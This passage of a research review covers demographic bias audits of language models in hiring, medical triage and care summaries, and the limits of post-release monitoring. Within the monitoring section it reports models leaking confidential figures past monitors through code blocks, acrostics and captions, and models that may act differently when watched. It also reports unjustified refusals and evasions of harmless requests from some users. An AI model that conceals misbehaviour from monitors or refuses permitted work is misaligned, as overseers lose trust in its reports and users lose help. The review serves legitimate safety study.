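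Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and sex from its recruiters, so they usually could not have directly treated men and women differently. The imbalance may instead come from job histories, search filters or the mix of vacancies, which a paired test of names would not detect. The comparison also included all available CVs, whether or not each person was qualified for the particular job, so a ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination.

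The study also recorded a small drift in the model's top suggestions, which gradually became more balanced over the 27 months even though nobody retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers think this may be because the mix of people in the database changed.

In another experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that evaluators rated female applicants lower than male ones, but that the gap disappeared when evaluators saw an AI's scores. Monash University's *How artificial intelligence is unmasking bias throughout the recruitment process* says that this experiment involved 500 technology recruiters, and that hiding applicants' sex also removed the gap. An employer might therefore get the same benefit without AI.

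The use of AI can also change who applies, which a test of the model's scores would not detect. Avery and colleagues found that women were more likely to complete an application when they knew an AI would assess it. In another experiment, Irlenbusch and colleagues found the opposite for women who disliked competition. These women did best when AI alone assessed them, but they underestimated their chances and applied least often.

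In an experiment in the Philippines, researchers randomly assigned applicants for customer service jobs to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The study covered 70,884 applications, and human recruiters made all the final decisions. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, with no loss of productivity among those hired. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that applicants also reported half as much gender discrimination after an AI interview as after a human one. The applicants' reports show how they felt they were treated, but do not establish whether men and women of equal ability had equal chances.

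### Whether recruiters correct a biased recommendation

The Danish recruiters' final lists were more balanced than the model's, but people do not always correct an AI in this way. In the experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), participants mostly followed a simulated AI's biased recommendations. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants who chose sensibly had to take two from one group and one from the other.

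Without AI, participants chose two White candidates for high-status jobs about half the time. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. The recommendations often influenced even people who rated them as poor. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to make people somewhat less likely to follow racial stereotypes, but the AI still influenced them.

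This experiment probably overstates how much a professional recruiter would defer to AI. The participants were members of the public who had little time and, because the candidates were equally qualified, no strong reason to disagree with a recommendation. Jobindex's recruiters could search for other candidates and expected to contact 15 to 25 people for each job. But hiring often involves close decisions between similar applicants.

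## Whether bias findings carry over: medicine, social care and conversation

In a hiring audit, it is clear which answer is better for applicants, because they want the interview, but it is often less clear which medical advice is better, because unnecessary and missed procedures can both harm patients. A summary of someone's care can also put them at a disadvantage, even if it contains no decision. Researchers have tested language models for unequal treatment in all these settings, but they measured what the models recommended or wrote, not what happened to real patients or users.

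### The same symptoms in different patients

Omar and colleagues (2025) made 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, keeping the clinical details identical but changing the patient's background. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York medical school behind the study.

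UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when these weren't clinically necessary. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised low-income patients to have no further tests. An audit that measured only the amount of care would have counted the unnecessary procedures as an advantage.

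Some of these differences might be partly justified. Homelessness carries health risks, so a doctor might reasonably ask a homeless patient more about mental health. Income does not change whether a patient needs a scan, though it may affect whether the patient can pay for one. But according to UCSF, the overall pattern did not match what doctors would recommend. UCSF also reports that changing the prompt reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, so a hospital relying on such a prompt would still have had to find the third of cases where it did not reduce bias.

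The extra mental health referrals also appeared in gastroenterology. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with four questions about each of 100 invented patients with digestive complaints. Each patient was described once without social details and 33 times with different backgrounds. Answers differed most often on the question about mental health. Compared with the version without social details, the odds of a referral were about 1.5 times as high for low-income or unemployed patients and about 1.6 times as high for Black homeless patients. The odds also rose for some transgender patients. If a model referred 20% of patients without social details, odds 1.5 times as high would mean referring about 27%.

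This is some evidence that a finding can carry over from emergency medicine to an outpatient clinic. However, the two studies share several researchers and a similar design, and an OpenAI model wrote the digestive cases. Levartovsky and colleagues combined the ten models' answers without comparing them by model, so a hospital can't tell from the results which models to avoid.

### A choice between two patients

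In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) made a model choose which of two patients should get a scarce resource, such as an early specialist appointment or a place in a home monitoring programme. They ran 30,618 comparisons across seven scenarios, varying eight patient characteristics. They always told the model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, so an unbiased model would choose each patient half the time. The table shows how much some of the characteristics changed a patient's chance of being chosen, averaged over both orders of presentation.

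| Patient | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | +30.7 |
| Black | White | +16.3 |
| Woman | Man | +6.8 |
| Unemployed | Hourly worker | −2.6 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | −8.9 |
| Major hospital donor | Non-donor | −18.0 |
| High-status job | Hourly worker | −19.5 |

Wealth and status counted against a patient here, whereas high-income patients got more scans in Omar and colleagues' study. The change of task may explain the difference, but the studies also used different models and signs of wealth. A general preference for disadvantaged people would explain many of the results, but not why the model chose unemployed patients slightly less often than hourly workers.

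Because the prompt made need and benefit equal, the differences have no medical justification, though some may have a practical one. Two of the scenarios involved money, and a chief executive may need a hospital foundation's financial support less than a cleaner does. The penalty for a high-status job was largest in the foundation scenario, but it appeared in all seven scenarios. Under some theories of fairness, people who are worse off should also get priority. Gandhi and Balas object mainly that the model applied such a preference without anyone having chosen or disclosed it.

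The experiment probably overstates what would happen in a hospital. The model could not declare a tie, suggest drawing lots or refer the question to a doctor, so even a weak preference could decide the choice. The order of the patients also influenced the model, which picked the first patient 76.6% of the time, about 27 points more than an even split. Only the difference between Indigenous and White patients had a larger effect. The preferences were fairly stable, since repeated identical requests produced the same choice about 93% of the time. But all the requests went to the alias gpt-5-chat-latest on a single day, October 8, 2025, and its behaviour in conversations about delusions had apparently reversed since August.

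### Rating the urgency of real cases

Triage nurses in emergency departments usually rate patients one at a time. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) had seven models do the same, on a scale from 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving care, to 5. They started with 205 real cases, removed those with mostly missing data, and made 12 versions of each remaining case, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups.

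The results varied widely by model. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average rating of 2.38 and White men 3.05, two-thirds of a level apart for the same symptoms. Llama 3.1 70B also showed a statistically significant difference by race, but the averages for all 12 groups were within 0.06 of one another, which would rarely matter in practice. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences. In the five models whose ratings differed significantly by race, Black patients received more urgent ratings on average than White patients of the same sex.

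When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men shrank from 0.66 to 0.23. As in Kaplan's experiments with fine-tuned models, a test with reasoning on would understate the gap that appears when reasoning is off.

The US triage guidelines used in the study contain no rules based on sex or race. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sex can sometimes be medically relevant, but its relevance would have to depend on the complaint. Medical relevance could not explain why one model's urgency ratings differed by sex while another's, for the same cases, did not.

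Ordinary errors were also common. In a separate test on 1,000 patients, GPT-4o with a simple prompt rated 32% as less urgent than nurses had. When the researchers added 40 similar past cases from the hospital's records to the prompt, this fell to 14%, and exact agreement with the nurses rose from 57% to 68%. Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy because the nurses could also be wrong. Still, the improvement supports the view that a hospital should test a model with its own data, since triage practice varies between hospitals and much of it is unpublished.

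In medicine, as in hiring, a paired test can miss bias that comes from a seemingly neutral rule. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes an older care management algorithm that underestimated Black patients' health needs because it based its predictions on cost. If a health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, predicted cost will understate Black patients' needs.

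### What a summary leaves out

Care services in the US and UK use language models to summarise case notes, which can go back decades. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether such summaries treat men and women alike. He took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a copy of each with the gender swapped. He excluded notes that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 3 and two older models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths.

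Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma used about 5% more terms for physical health and 8% more for mental health when the person was a man. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only health complications. Rickman found only 18 cases of invented diagnoses across all the summaries, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out about women.

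A general bias test would probably not detect this. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering checks whether a model gives stereotyped answers, but a summary can omit an illness and still be accurate and free of stereotypes. A reader who saw only the woman's summary would have no reason to suspect that the man's was more detailed.

Social services allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary makes her sound more capable than she is may wait longer for help. Two automatic measures of tone rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, and a test that equates positive language with good treatment would count this in women's favour. A tester has to know how social workers use the notes to recognise the risk.

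The differences have no medical justification, since the paired notes described the same needs. The study measured the wording of summaries, not the services people received, so it doesn't show whether the differences would change anyone's care. A social worker who visits the person may notice what the summary omitted, though a busy team might use summaries to decide whom to visit first. The average differences were modest, and Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024.

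Llama 3's good result may not hold for other kinds of summary. Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia material. A local authority that wanted to use Llama 3 for hospital discharge letters would need to test it again, even though the task is still summarising.

### Dialect and stated identity

In conversation, users may state their race or nationality, or reveal it through the way they write. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models judge people by their use of African American English. They adapted an older experiment in which people hear recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. They gave models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writers' traits.

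*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that the models Hofmann and colleagues tested described African Americans comparatively favourably when the prompt named their race, but associated African American English with negative traits. The contrast was strongest in the newer models trained with human feedback, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A reviewer who tested only with stated race might have thought that this training had removed the bias.

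*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. It used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version with the same intent. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and articulation, first alone and then side by side with its counterpart.

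The researchers measured the gap with an effect size, d, which is the average difference between paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If standard English tweets scored 0.4 points higher for articulation on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.8, d would be 0.5, a medium effect. With separate ratings, d for articulation ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 across the three models, in favour of standard English. Most other effects were smaller.

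The gap generally grew when the models were given both tweets together. DeepSeek-V3's average d rose by 52%, but other versions of Llama did not consistently show an increase. Tests with names had produced conflicting results when models compared candidates side by side, so neither set of studies shows that comparison always increases bias.

Naming the dialect also had mixed effects. It widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in side-by-side ratings, but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when they rated tweets separately. Kondapally and colleagues see a conflict with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that explicit labels produced more favourable judgements. But the two results may be compatible, because telling a model that a tweet is in African American English differs from telling it that the author is Black.

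These ratings are opinions about tweets, not decisions about people. A lower rating for formal style might be relevant to a job writing formal letters, but dialect does not justify a lower rating for intelligence. The bias could affect hiring if an employer used a model to assess written answers or interview transcripts. Audits that change only the name on a résumé written in standard English would not detect it.

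Haq and Saldías compared dialect with stated identity directly. They asked two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

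Qwen always answered. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White, and there is no practical reason to refuse an encyclopedia sentence on those grounds. Nearly all the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Out of roughly 2,200 requests for each type of user, the evasions included:

| User | Evasions |
|---|---|
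| Said he was Black | 630 |
| Wrote in African American English | 116 |
| Wrote in standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Wrote in Singaporean English | 16 |

Haq and Saldías call the low evasion rates for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect got around the model's safety training. Their figures do not support this for African American English, because standard English without a stated identity led to slightly fewer evasions. Stating an identity seems to have made more difference than using dialect. Some evasions may also have occurred because the model failed to identify what the user wanted.

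The models' answers were slightly more negative in tone when the instruction was in dialect, but the differences from standard English were no larger than 0.016 on a measure based on a probability from 0 to 1. The experiment used only one invented instruction for each dialect, refined with a language model's help, so it provides little evidence about how the models would treat someone who writes in dialect throughout a conversation.

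### Users with less education or weaker English

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. Accuracy dropped most for users described as both.

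Claude refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language. A simpler explanation might suit someone with less schooling, but nothing justifies choosing the wrong answer to the same question. All three models tested are now old, and the biographies may have exaggerated the effect, because language models wrote most of them and tend to caricature the people they portray.

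More recent evidence suggests that weaker English can still lead to worse answers. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models on 5,000 English translations of real Chinese requests for writing tasks, such as drafting or editing a text. The translations varied in fluency. A separate model scored aspects of their fluency from 1 to 4, and a different one scored the quality of the replies from 1 to 5.

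A one-point improvement in one aspect of the request, such as vocabulary or organisation, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04–0.14 points. Raising one aspect from the lowest level to the highest would therefore improve the reply by 0.12–0.42 points. The models rarely copied spelling and grammatical mistakes, but a request with weak vocabulary or organisation tended to get a reply with the same weakness. This particularly disadvantages people who use a model because they find writing in English difficult.

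Part of the difference may be unavoidable, since a poorly organised request gives a model less usable information. Zhou and colleagues tried to keep the meaning constant, but human readers gave a sample of the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving it, so some information was probably lost. A model judged the replies, and its judgements agreed only moderately with those of human judges. The experiment did not vary the user's education or include the leading commercial models, so it updates only part of the 2024 finding.

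People with weaker English can also write in their own language, and how well that works depends on the task. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four commercial models on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. Accuracy was almost the same in the two languages for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 2.5 points higher in English for Grok 4. Individual answers often changed with the language, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

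The result was different for questions about current events, where every model tested in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) was least accurate in Hindi. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% in Russian and 90% in Hindi, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had gaps of about 13 points between their best and worst regions. The news sources available in each language may explain part of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found an even larger gap in knowledge of everyday life, with models correctly answering 79% of questions about US culture and 12% about Ethiopian culture. A model's score on an engineering exam in Persian is therefore a poor guide to how well it will answer an Iranian user's questions about local services.

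### What could have been predicted from other settings

A reviewer who knew the hiring results might have expected later models to favour Black people and women when a prompt stated race or sex. That would have been right for the forced choices between patients and for Black patients' urgency ratings in several models. But a forecast based on Gao and colleagues' hiring test, where the largest racial gap was 3 points, would have badly underestimated the gap between Black and White patients in the forced choices, which was 16 points.

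The same forecast would have been wrong for Gemma's care summaries, its refusals to users who said they were Black, and the ratings of tweets in African American English. Research on people would not always have led to a correct forecast either. Gandhi and Balas note that hospitals have often favored wealthy and well-connected patients, whereas the model they tested did the reverse.

It would have been easier to predict which problems to test for. Order effects were already known from other tasks, and linguists had studied prejudice against dialects long before language models existed. Someone who worked in social care could have suggested checking whether summaries left out women's illnesses. Running that test would have been harder for a provider than for the local authority, which already had the London notes. The notes were confidential, and Rickman had to analyse them in a secure environment,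 without cloud computers.

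## What monitoring after release can detect, and what it misses

Once a model is in use, its provider has users' conversations and no longer has to guess what people will ask. Outsiders have less evidence, but they can question the model themselves and collect users' public complaints. A fault that is clear in one of these sources may not appear in the others.

### Graders on live traffic

A provider can check real conversations with the same kind of grader that OpenAI uses in deployment simulation, and track the share it flags from week to week. The replies in these conversations reflect the system prompt, filters and memory that users get. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI expects disallowed content to be less common in use than it forecast before release, because the forecasts cover the model without its other safeguards.

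When a fault is rare, the grader's own mistakes can swamp it. Suppose that 20 replies in 100,000 contain the fault, and that the grader catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of good replies. It will flag 18 bad replies and about 100 good ones. If the fault doubles to 40 in 100,000, the total rises from 118 to 136, an increase of only 15%. A provider that knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

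true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

With 118 flags, the estimated fault rate is (0.00118 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 20 in 100,000. But if the false alarm rate were 0.118% rather than 0.1%, all 118 flags could be false alarms. The provider therefore has to know the false alarm rate very precisely.

Graders are also weak on faults their instructions do not describe. OpenAI measured this in a monitor that rates its employees' sessions with coding agents from 0 to 4 for severity. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled severity 3, the monitor gave at least a 3 in 97.6% of attempts. The researchers then deleted a category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and had it judge examples from that category, to simulate a fault nobody had anticipated. It rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3.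 OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so most examples of a new fault would have gone unread. The company is adding steps to bring unusual cases with lower ratings to a reviewer.

Protecting users' privacy can create false alarms. OpenAI suspects that its software for removing identifying details causes false alarms about fabricated facts. For example, if the software changed a name in a user's document but not in the model's summary of it, the name in the summary could look fabricated.

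Monitors for agents often read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, but Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes almost none, so the monitor has less evidence. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to. In one test, both models covertly leaked the same confidential figures. A monitor that saw only their actions caught Astra more often than Sol, because Astra usually hid the figures in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used acrostics and picture captions. A low number of flags may therefore mean that a model behaved well or that it concealed its misbehaviour.

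### Summaries that hide individuals

To discover a use or fault that no grader describes, a provider has to look at what people are doing, and its staff should not read millions of private conversations. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic designed a tool called Clio in 2024 to get around this. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details, and records features such as the language and the topic.
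2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without personal details. Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations.
4. A model arranges the remaining groups into broader ones, and Anthropic's analysts browse the result from general topics down to narrow ones.

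Anthropic used Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations, to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a grader that read them one at a time would have passed them all. Clio also revealed that Anthropic's other monitors had flagged harmless discussions of combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

Protecting privacy this way reduces the detail that monitoring can show. Tamkin and colleagues, as quoted by Rao and colleagues, call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". For example, a tool that analyses a million conversations and discards every group smaller than 1,000 can't show any use that makes up less than 0.1% of the sample, however dangerous. Lowering the limit to 20 would reveal rarer uses, but 20 conversations about an unusual illness in one town might identify the patients.

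Clio's summaries also omit much of what a study of unequal treatment would need. A group called "help with job applications" shows that people ask for such help, but not whether the model gave women and men equally good advice. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio cannot establish what users intended, and that conversations alone do not show the full effects on society.

### Changing the name on real requests

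OpenAI studied unequal treatment more directly in 2024. ChatGPT may know a user's name from the user's settings or an earlier conversation. The researchers took real requests, had models answer each one with different names for the user, and used another model to judge whether differences between the replies reflected a harmful stereotype. Using a model as the judge let them study private requests without having people read them. The study covered 66 tasks in nine domains, six models, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

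The quality of the replies was about the same for all groups. Differences between replies reflected a harmful stereotype in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains for older models. Open-ended tasks such as writing a story had the highest rates. Human raters agreed with the judging model more than 90% of the time for gender, but less often for race and ethnicity, so those results are less certain.

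The average of 0.1% can be misleading, because a name is irrelevant to most requests. A rate of 1% in a tenth of all requests and zero in the rest would give the same average. The study would still have missed much of the unequal treatment that researchers have found elsewhere, because it used mainly English text and common US names. Many users also never give a name, but may reveal their background in other ways, such as dialect.

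The method combines monitoring and testing, because it used requests from users but did not send them the replies. OpenAI has since made it a pre-release test, the one it ran on GPT-5.6 with men's and women's names. A lower score than in 2024 would not by itself show that bias had fallen, because both the requests and the scoring have changed.

### Asking the same questions again

An outsider without access to any conversations can ask a model the same questions at intervals, as Vasilyev did for a month. To distinguish a change in the model from chance, the tester should:

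1. Choose the questions, wording and settings in advance, and ask for answers in a form that is easy to compare.
2. Run a null test by asking every question twice on the same day.
3. Ask the questions again after the suspected update, and compare each answer with the earlier answer to the same question.
4. Work out the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, keeping all the answers to a question together.
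5. Decide beforehand how many times to check, and require stronger evidence if there will be many checks.

Language models can word their answers to the same prompt differently even when the model hasn't changed. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated identical prompts with the randomness setting at zero and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. This ratio averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini, or about seven different wordings in 30 runs, and 0.09 for a Llama model running on the researcher's own hardware. At a setting of 0.7, almost every answer was different. Nicholson counted any difference in wording, so many of these answers may have meant the same thing. A tester who compares exact texts can therefore mistake rewording for a change in the model, and does better comparing multiple-choice answers or scores.

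### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a model the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice on a Monday, and 70 answers (7%) differ between the two runs. A week later, after a suspected update, 100 answers (10%) differ from those in the first run. Without the second Monday run, the tester might report that the update had changed 10% of the answers, though that is only three percentage points more than the chance variation between Monday's runs.

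To find out whether chance could also explain the excess, the tester looks at each question. Say that 40 questions gave different answers in both comparisons, perhaps because the model finds them hard. Another 30 differed only in the null test and 60 only after the suspected update. If the model had not changed, the two smaller groups should be about equal. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used for pairs of job applicants, gives

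(|60 − 30| − 1)² / (60 + 30) = 841 / 90 ≈ 9.3.

This is well above the usual threshold of 3.84, and chance would produce a value that large only about 0.2% of the time. With 200 questions and the same percentages, the groups would be 12 and 6 and the result would be 1.4, so the tester would have no good evidence of a change.

Resampling shows how large the change might be. A computer draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the excess. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results would run from about one to five points. The computer has to draw whole questions rather than individual answers because repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence. A hundred answers to each of ten questions still show how the model handles only ten questions.

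How often to repeat each question depends on how erratic the model is. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied this for questions about which brands to buy. If V is the variance between questions, W the variance between repeated answers to one question, and n the number of runs, the reliability of the average answers is

V / (V + W/n).

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a tester needs n = 4W/V runs, a number that can be estimated from a small pilot. Across 250 different questions, one or two runs were enough. For five versions of a single question about gifts, reliability was only 0.27 after five runs. The formula then gives about 54 runs, but the estimate was too uncertain to support a specific number. Żatuchin originally recommended set numbers of runs but withdrew them after finding that they were based on synthetic data that had replaced the real data by mistake. All the studies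 come from one research group, whose company sells a product based on the method.

### Checking too often, and changes that cancel out

A tester who checks a model every day will eventually get a false alarm, even if the model hasn't changed. With 30 independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Checks that all use the same first run are not independent, so the real figure would differ, but it would still be far above 5%. The tester can correct for this by dividing 5% by the number of checks. For 30 checks the threshold becomes 0.17%, so the result in the example, at about 0.2%, is just short of significant. For 12 weekly checks the threshold would be 0.42%, and the same result would be significant. The tester can also ask a second set of questions on the first day and repeat them only if the main set shows a change, as a fresh test of that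 result.

Providers face the same problem when they compare many categories at once. OpenAI used McNemar's test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult prompts in eight categories. The share of acceptable replies fell significantly for gore, from 86.7% to 70.3%, and for sexual content, from 85.7% to 80.6%. The fall for hate, from 90.4% to 82.7%, was larger than the fall for sexual content but was not significant. That can happen if a category has fewer prompts, or if more replies switched between acceptable and unacceptable in both directions. Even if the model had not changed, eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

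Counting changed answers can miss a real change. Suppose that a model answers "yes" to a question half the time, and 90% of the time after an update. Two answers from the old model disagree half the time. An old answer and a new one disagree with probability

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5,

which is exactly the same. A tester therefore needs to compare how often the model gives each answer, as well as how many answers differ. Repeated questions also miss new uses and faults outside their subjects, and they seldom identify the cause of a change.

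### Complaints and incident databases

User reports can reveal faults that nobody had thought to measure, as they did with GPT-4o and Claude Code. Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, collect reports of harm. Stein and colleagues note that such databases draw on public channels, so a harm that stays inside a hospital or a company's hiring system may never reach them. The databases also define incidents differently, which makes their totals hard to compare.

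A participant in one of NIST's workshops complained that the incidents people monitor are "so dependent on news coverage". One prominent story can lead journalists to look for similar cases and teach users to recognise them. The count then rises even if the harm does not. It depends on three quantities:

reports = number of uses × rate of harm × share of harms reported.

Suppose that people use a system a million times in one year, it harms one person in every 1,000 uses, and 1% of those harmed report it, producing ten reports. The next year, use doubles, the rate of harm halves and, after a newspaper investigation, 3% of those harmed report it. Reports triple to 30, although the system is safer and the number of people harmed is still 1,000. Databases usually record the reports but not the number of uses, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

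Feedback collected inside a product is also unrepresentative. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that most users ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer are mainly unhappy. OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

Even in the same conversations, a model's measured improvement can depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per reply. On the flagged conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. The new model made more claims per reply, so each reply had more chances to contain an error.

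Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, and they partly make up for this by comparing the share of reports that concern each kind of problem. Similarly, if 15% of Hindi speakers' complaints about a language model concern wrong medical advice, compared with 5% of other users' complaints, the difference is a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove that Hindi speakers get worse medical advice, because they might complain less about other things.

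### Finding out who the users are

A provider can measure the overall error rate without knowing anything about its users, but to compare groups it has to know who belongs to each, and often it does not. Rao and colleagues report that monitors lack even basic information about whether users are children, doctors or carers for the elderly, although the consequences of an error depend on who the user is.

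One option is to guess from names, as the study of ChatGPT's users did for gender. Wrong guesses make a real gap look smaller. Imagine two groups that get wrong answers 10% and 5% of the time, and a method that puts people in the right group 80% of the time. If the groups are the same size, the people it assigns to the first will have an error rate of

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%,

and those it assigns to the second will have a rate of 6%. A gap of five points has shrunk to three.

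The distortion is much worse for a small minority. If the first group makes up 2% of users, and the method recognises 80% of its members but wrongly includes 5% of everyone else, only about a quarter of the people it labels as members actually belong to the group. The five-point gap would then look like 1.2 points. These calculations assume that wrong guesses are unrelated to how the model treats people, which may be false because a model can respond to the name itself. People with distinctive names may then get worse treatment than other members of their group, and a study that relies on names would exaggerate the gap.

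Asking users directly avoids guesswork, but only some will answer. Suppose that 10% of users in each of two groups are dissatisfied, and that 10% of satisfied users in both groups fill in a survey. If 30% of dissatisfied users respond in the first group and 15% in the second, the survey will show dissatisfaction of 25% and 14%, even though the groups are equally dissatisfied. A survey can also hide a real gap, if people who distrust the company are both the worst served and the least willing to tell it their ethnicity.

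The strongest evidence about a model's effects comes from linking conversations or decisions to later outcomes. Stein and colleagues want governments to connect data on how people use AI with data on incidents and wider effects. They point to the US drug regulator, which combines figures for the whole population with doctors' observations of individual patients. A hospital could check whether patients whom a model advised to wait had more emergency admissions in one group than in another.

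Such data arrive late and are often missing for the people a model may have wrongly passed over. An employer learns how well the applicants it hired perform, but never how the rejected ones would have performed. If a model sends fewer patients from one group for scans, doctors will find fewer of that group's tumours, and the records may make the low referral rate look correct. Linking records also increases the risk to privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details in an incident report can identify someone even when the report omits their name.

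### Harm that no individual can see

Some harms never lead to a complaint because no user can notice them. Imagine that a chatbot advises men applying for a certain job to ask for £40,000 and equally qualified women to ask for £39,000. Each woman gets a polite, plausible answer and cannot see what the chatbot told the men. If 100,000 women follow the advice, together they will ask for £100 million a year less than if they had received the same advice as the men, and incident databases may contain no record of it.

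A grader that reads one reply at a time would miss this too. Sending the same request under different names would reveal it, as would comparing average answers for large groups of men and women. Both methods require someone to already suspect that salaries are worth checking. In a study cited by Rao and colleagues, the researchers ask how any reporting system could capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be "unobservable at the individual level".

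### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026) surveys the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by US federal staff and about 200 outside experts. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by subject, and the report divides monitoring into six categories.

| Category | What it checks | Example of a difficulty |
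|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable answer keys for real use |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Quality and openness towards users | Little knowledge of who the users are |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Models that may behave differently when watched |
| Compliance | Laws and other rules | Little tracking of broken terms of service |
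| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | No settled measures of benefit or harm |

In every category, practitioners have no trusted standards for what to measure and how, and companies share little of what they find. Human factors came up more often among workshop participants than in the research papers, and security came up less often. Rao and colleagues think this may mean researchers have neglected the relationship between systems and their users.

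The survey is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails. One participant asked how to tell whether some groups suffer an adverse event more often than others, and the document gives no method. It also excludes broader social and economic statistics, where some unequal effects would be easiest to see.

### How much harm comes before detection

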